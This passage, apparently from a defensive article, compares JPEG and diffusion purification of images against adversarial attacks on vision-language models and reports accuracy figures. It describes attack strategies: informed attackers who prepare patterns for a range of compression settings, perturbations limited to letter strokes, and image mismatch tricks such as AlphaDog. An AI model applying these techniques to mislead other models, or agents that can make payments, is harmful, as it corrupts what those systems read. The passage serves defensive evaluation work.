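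An attacker only needs to know a range that includes the exact setting. In a separate test, the model answered questions about text in photographs whose pixel values had been changed by at most 8 levels. Against patterns prepared for JPEG qualities of 60 to 95, compression at quality 20 left accuracy at 66.9 per cent. Adding a pattern prepared for qualities down to 10 reduced this to 57.1 per cent. Accuracy without compression was 22.8 per cent, so the defence still helped, but part of its apparent strength came from using a setting the attacker hadn't anticipated.

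The results for diffusion are more encouraging, though less certain. The gap between diffusion and JPEG is too large to be due to chance, even with only 60 pages. But the last column shows the results of only one attack, and Lin, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack could lower the diffusion scores further.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the purifier DiffCAP against attackers who knew about the defence and found that it held up well. On questions about text, however, one of the paper's two informed attacks did less damage to LLaVA-1.5 than an uninformed one, leaving accuracy at 24.3 instead of 22.7 per cent. An informed attacker could have reused the uninformed pattern, so the search for a better one had probably fallen short. In the shopping test, which allowed much larger changes, an informed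 attack reduced accuracy with DiffCAP from 25 to 10 per cent on a sample of 20 pages.

A fixed, documented preprocessing procedure makes errors reproducible but gives an attacker a definite target. Keeping the procedure secret offers limited protection and conflicts with the reasons for documenting it.

### The cost in small text

Purification removes faint, fine patterns, which can include the details of small text. Fu and colleagues measured the effect on LLaVA-1.5's accuracy using 500 images each from TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and VQAv2, which asks general questions about photographs. The attacks in this comparison changed pixel values by at most 4 levels, and the attacker didn't know the defence. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

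| Defence | Text, clean | Text, attacked | General, clean | General, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| JPEG layer with trained settings | 34.6 | 21.1 | 68.8 | 45.8 |
| DiffCAP | 28.3 | 28.9 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| DiffPure, an older diffusion purifier | 20.9 | 22.2 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Vision encoder retrained on attacked images | 27.6 | 10.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

With DiffPure, the model lost 44 per cent of its original accuracy on reading text but only 10 per cent on general questions. Retraining the encoder instead of processing the image also made the model worse at reading.

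Whether a defence is worthwhile depends partly on how common attacks are. The JPEG layer improves overall accuracy on text only when more than about 11 per cent of images are attacked. For DiffCAP the threshold is 23 per cent on text and 6 per cent on general questions. Attacks on an ordinary collection of receipts are presumably much rarer. A defence could still be worth using below these thresholds if a successful attack would do far more harm than an ordinary misreading, such as when an agent can make payments.

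Careless resizing makes the loss of accuracy much larger. Diffusion purifiers often work at a small fixed size, and Lin, Guo and colleagues found that shrinking every image to 256 × 256 pixels for purification lowered the TextVQA score by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at the original resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points, but this required a vote among 20 purified copies. At 1.41 seconds per copy, that takes about 28 seconds per image before the model answers. Averaging over four copies was faster but lowered the score by 10.8 points.

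The same study suggests that purifying the background and leaving the text alone would not work, because the pixels that need protection are largely the ones where purification reduces accuracy. Attacks that changed only the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64 per cent of images, compared with 5 per cent for attacks on an equal area without text. On the shopping pages, purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else had almost no effect.

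This also limits how far the settings can be strengthened. On the shopping pages, JPEG at quality 10 raised accuracy under uninformed attack from 40.0 to 68.3 per cent, but the drop in accuracy on clean pages grew from 3.0 to 7.5 points. The products on those pages were large photos, and small print would probably suffer more.

### Why a mismatch is easier to remove

A fixed rule works much better against attacks such as AlphaDog, which depend on the person and the model receiving different pictures. Once both receive the same composited image, knowing the rule doesn't help the attacker, because that image has no opacity values left to exploit.

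This fix also preserves fine detail, since neither compositing nor applying the orientation tag blurs the image. Somebody who looks at a preview of the final image can catch text that appears only after shrinking.

A pattern like PrivMark's is different because it is in the image that both the person and the model receive. The person may notice a faint texture or nothing at all, but the pattern changes the model's answer. No rule about file formats can separate that texture from the paper grain, print dots and thin strokes of a genuine document. A company that uses a model to read invoices can therefore adopt a compositing rule with little risk, but it should measure how many digits a purifier makes the model misread before using one.
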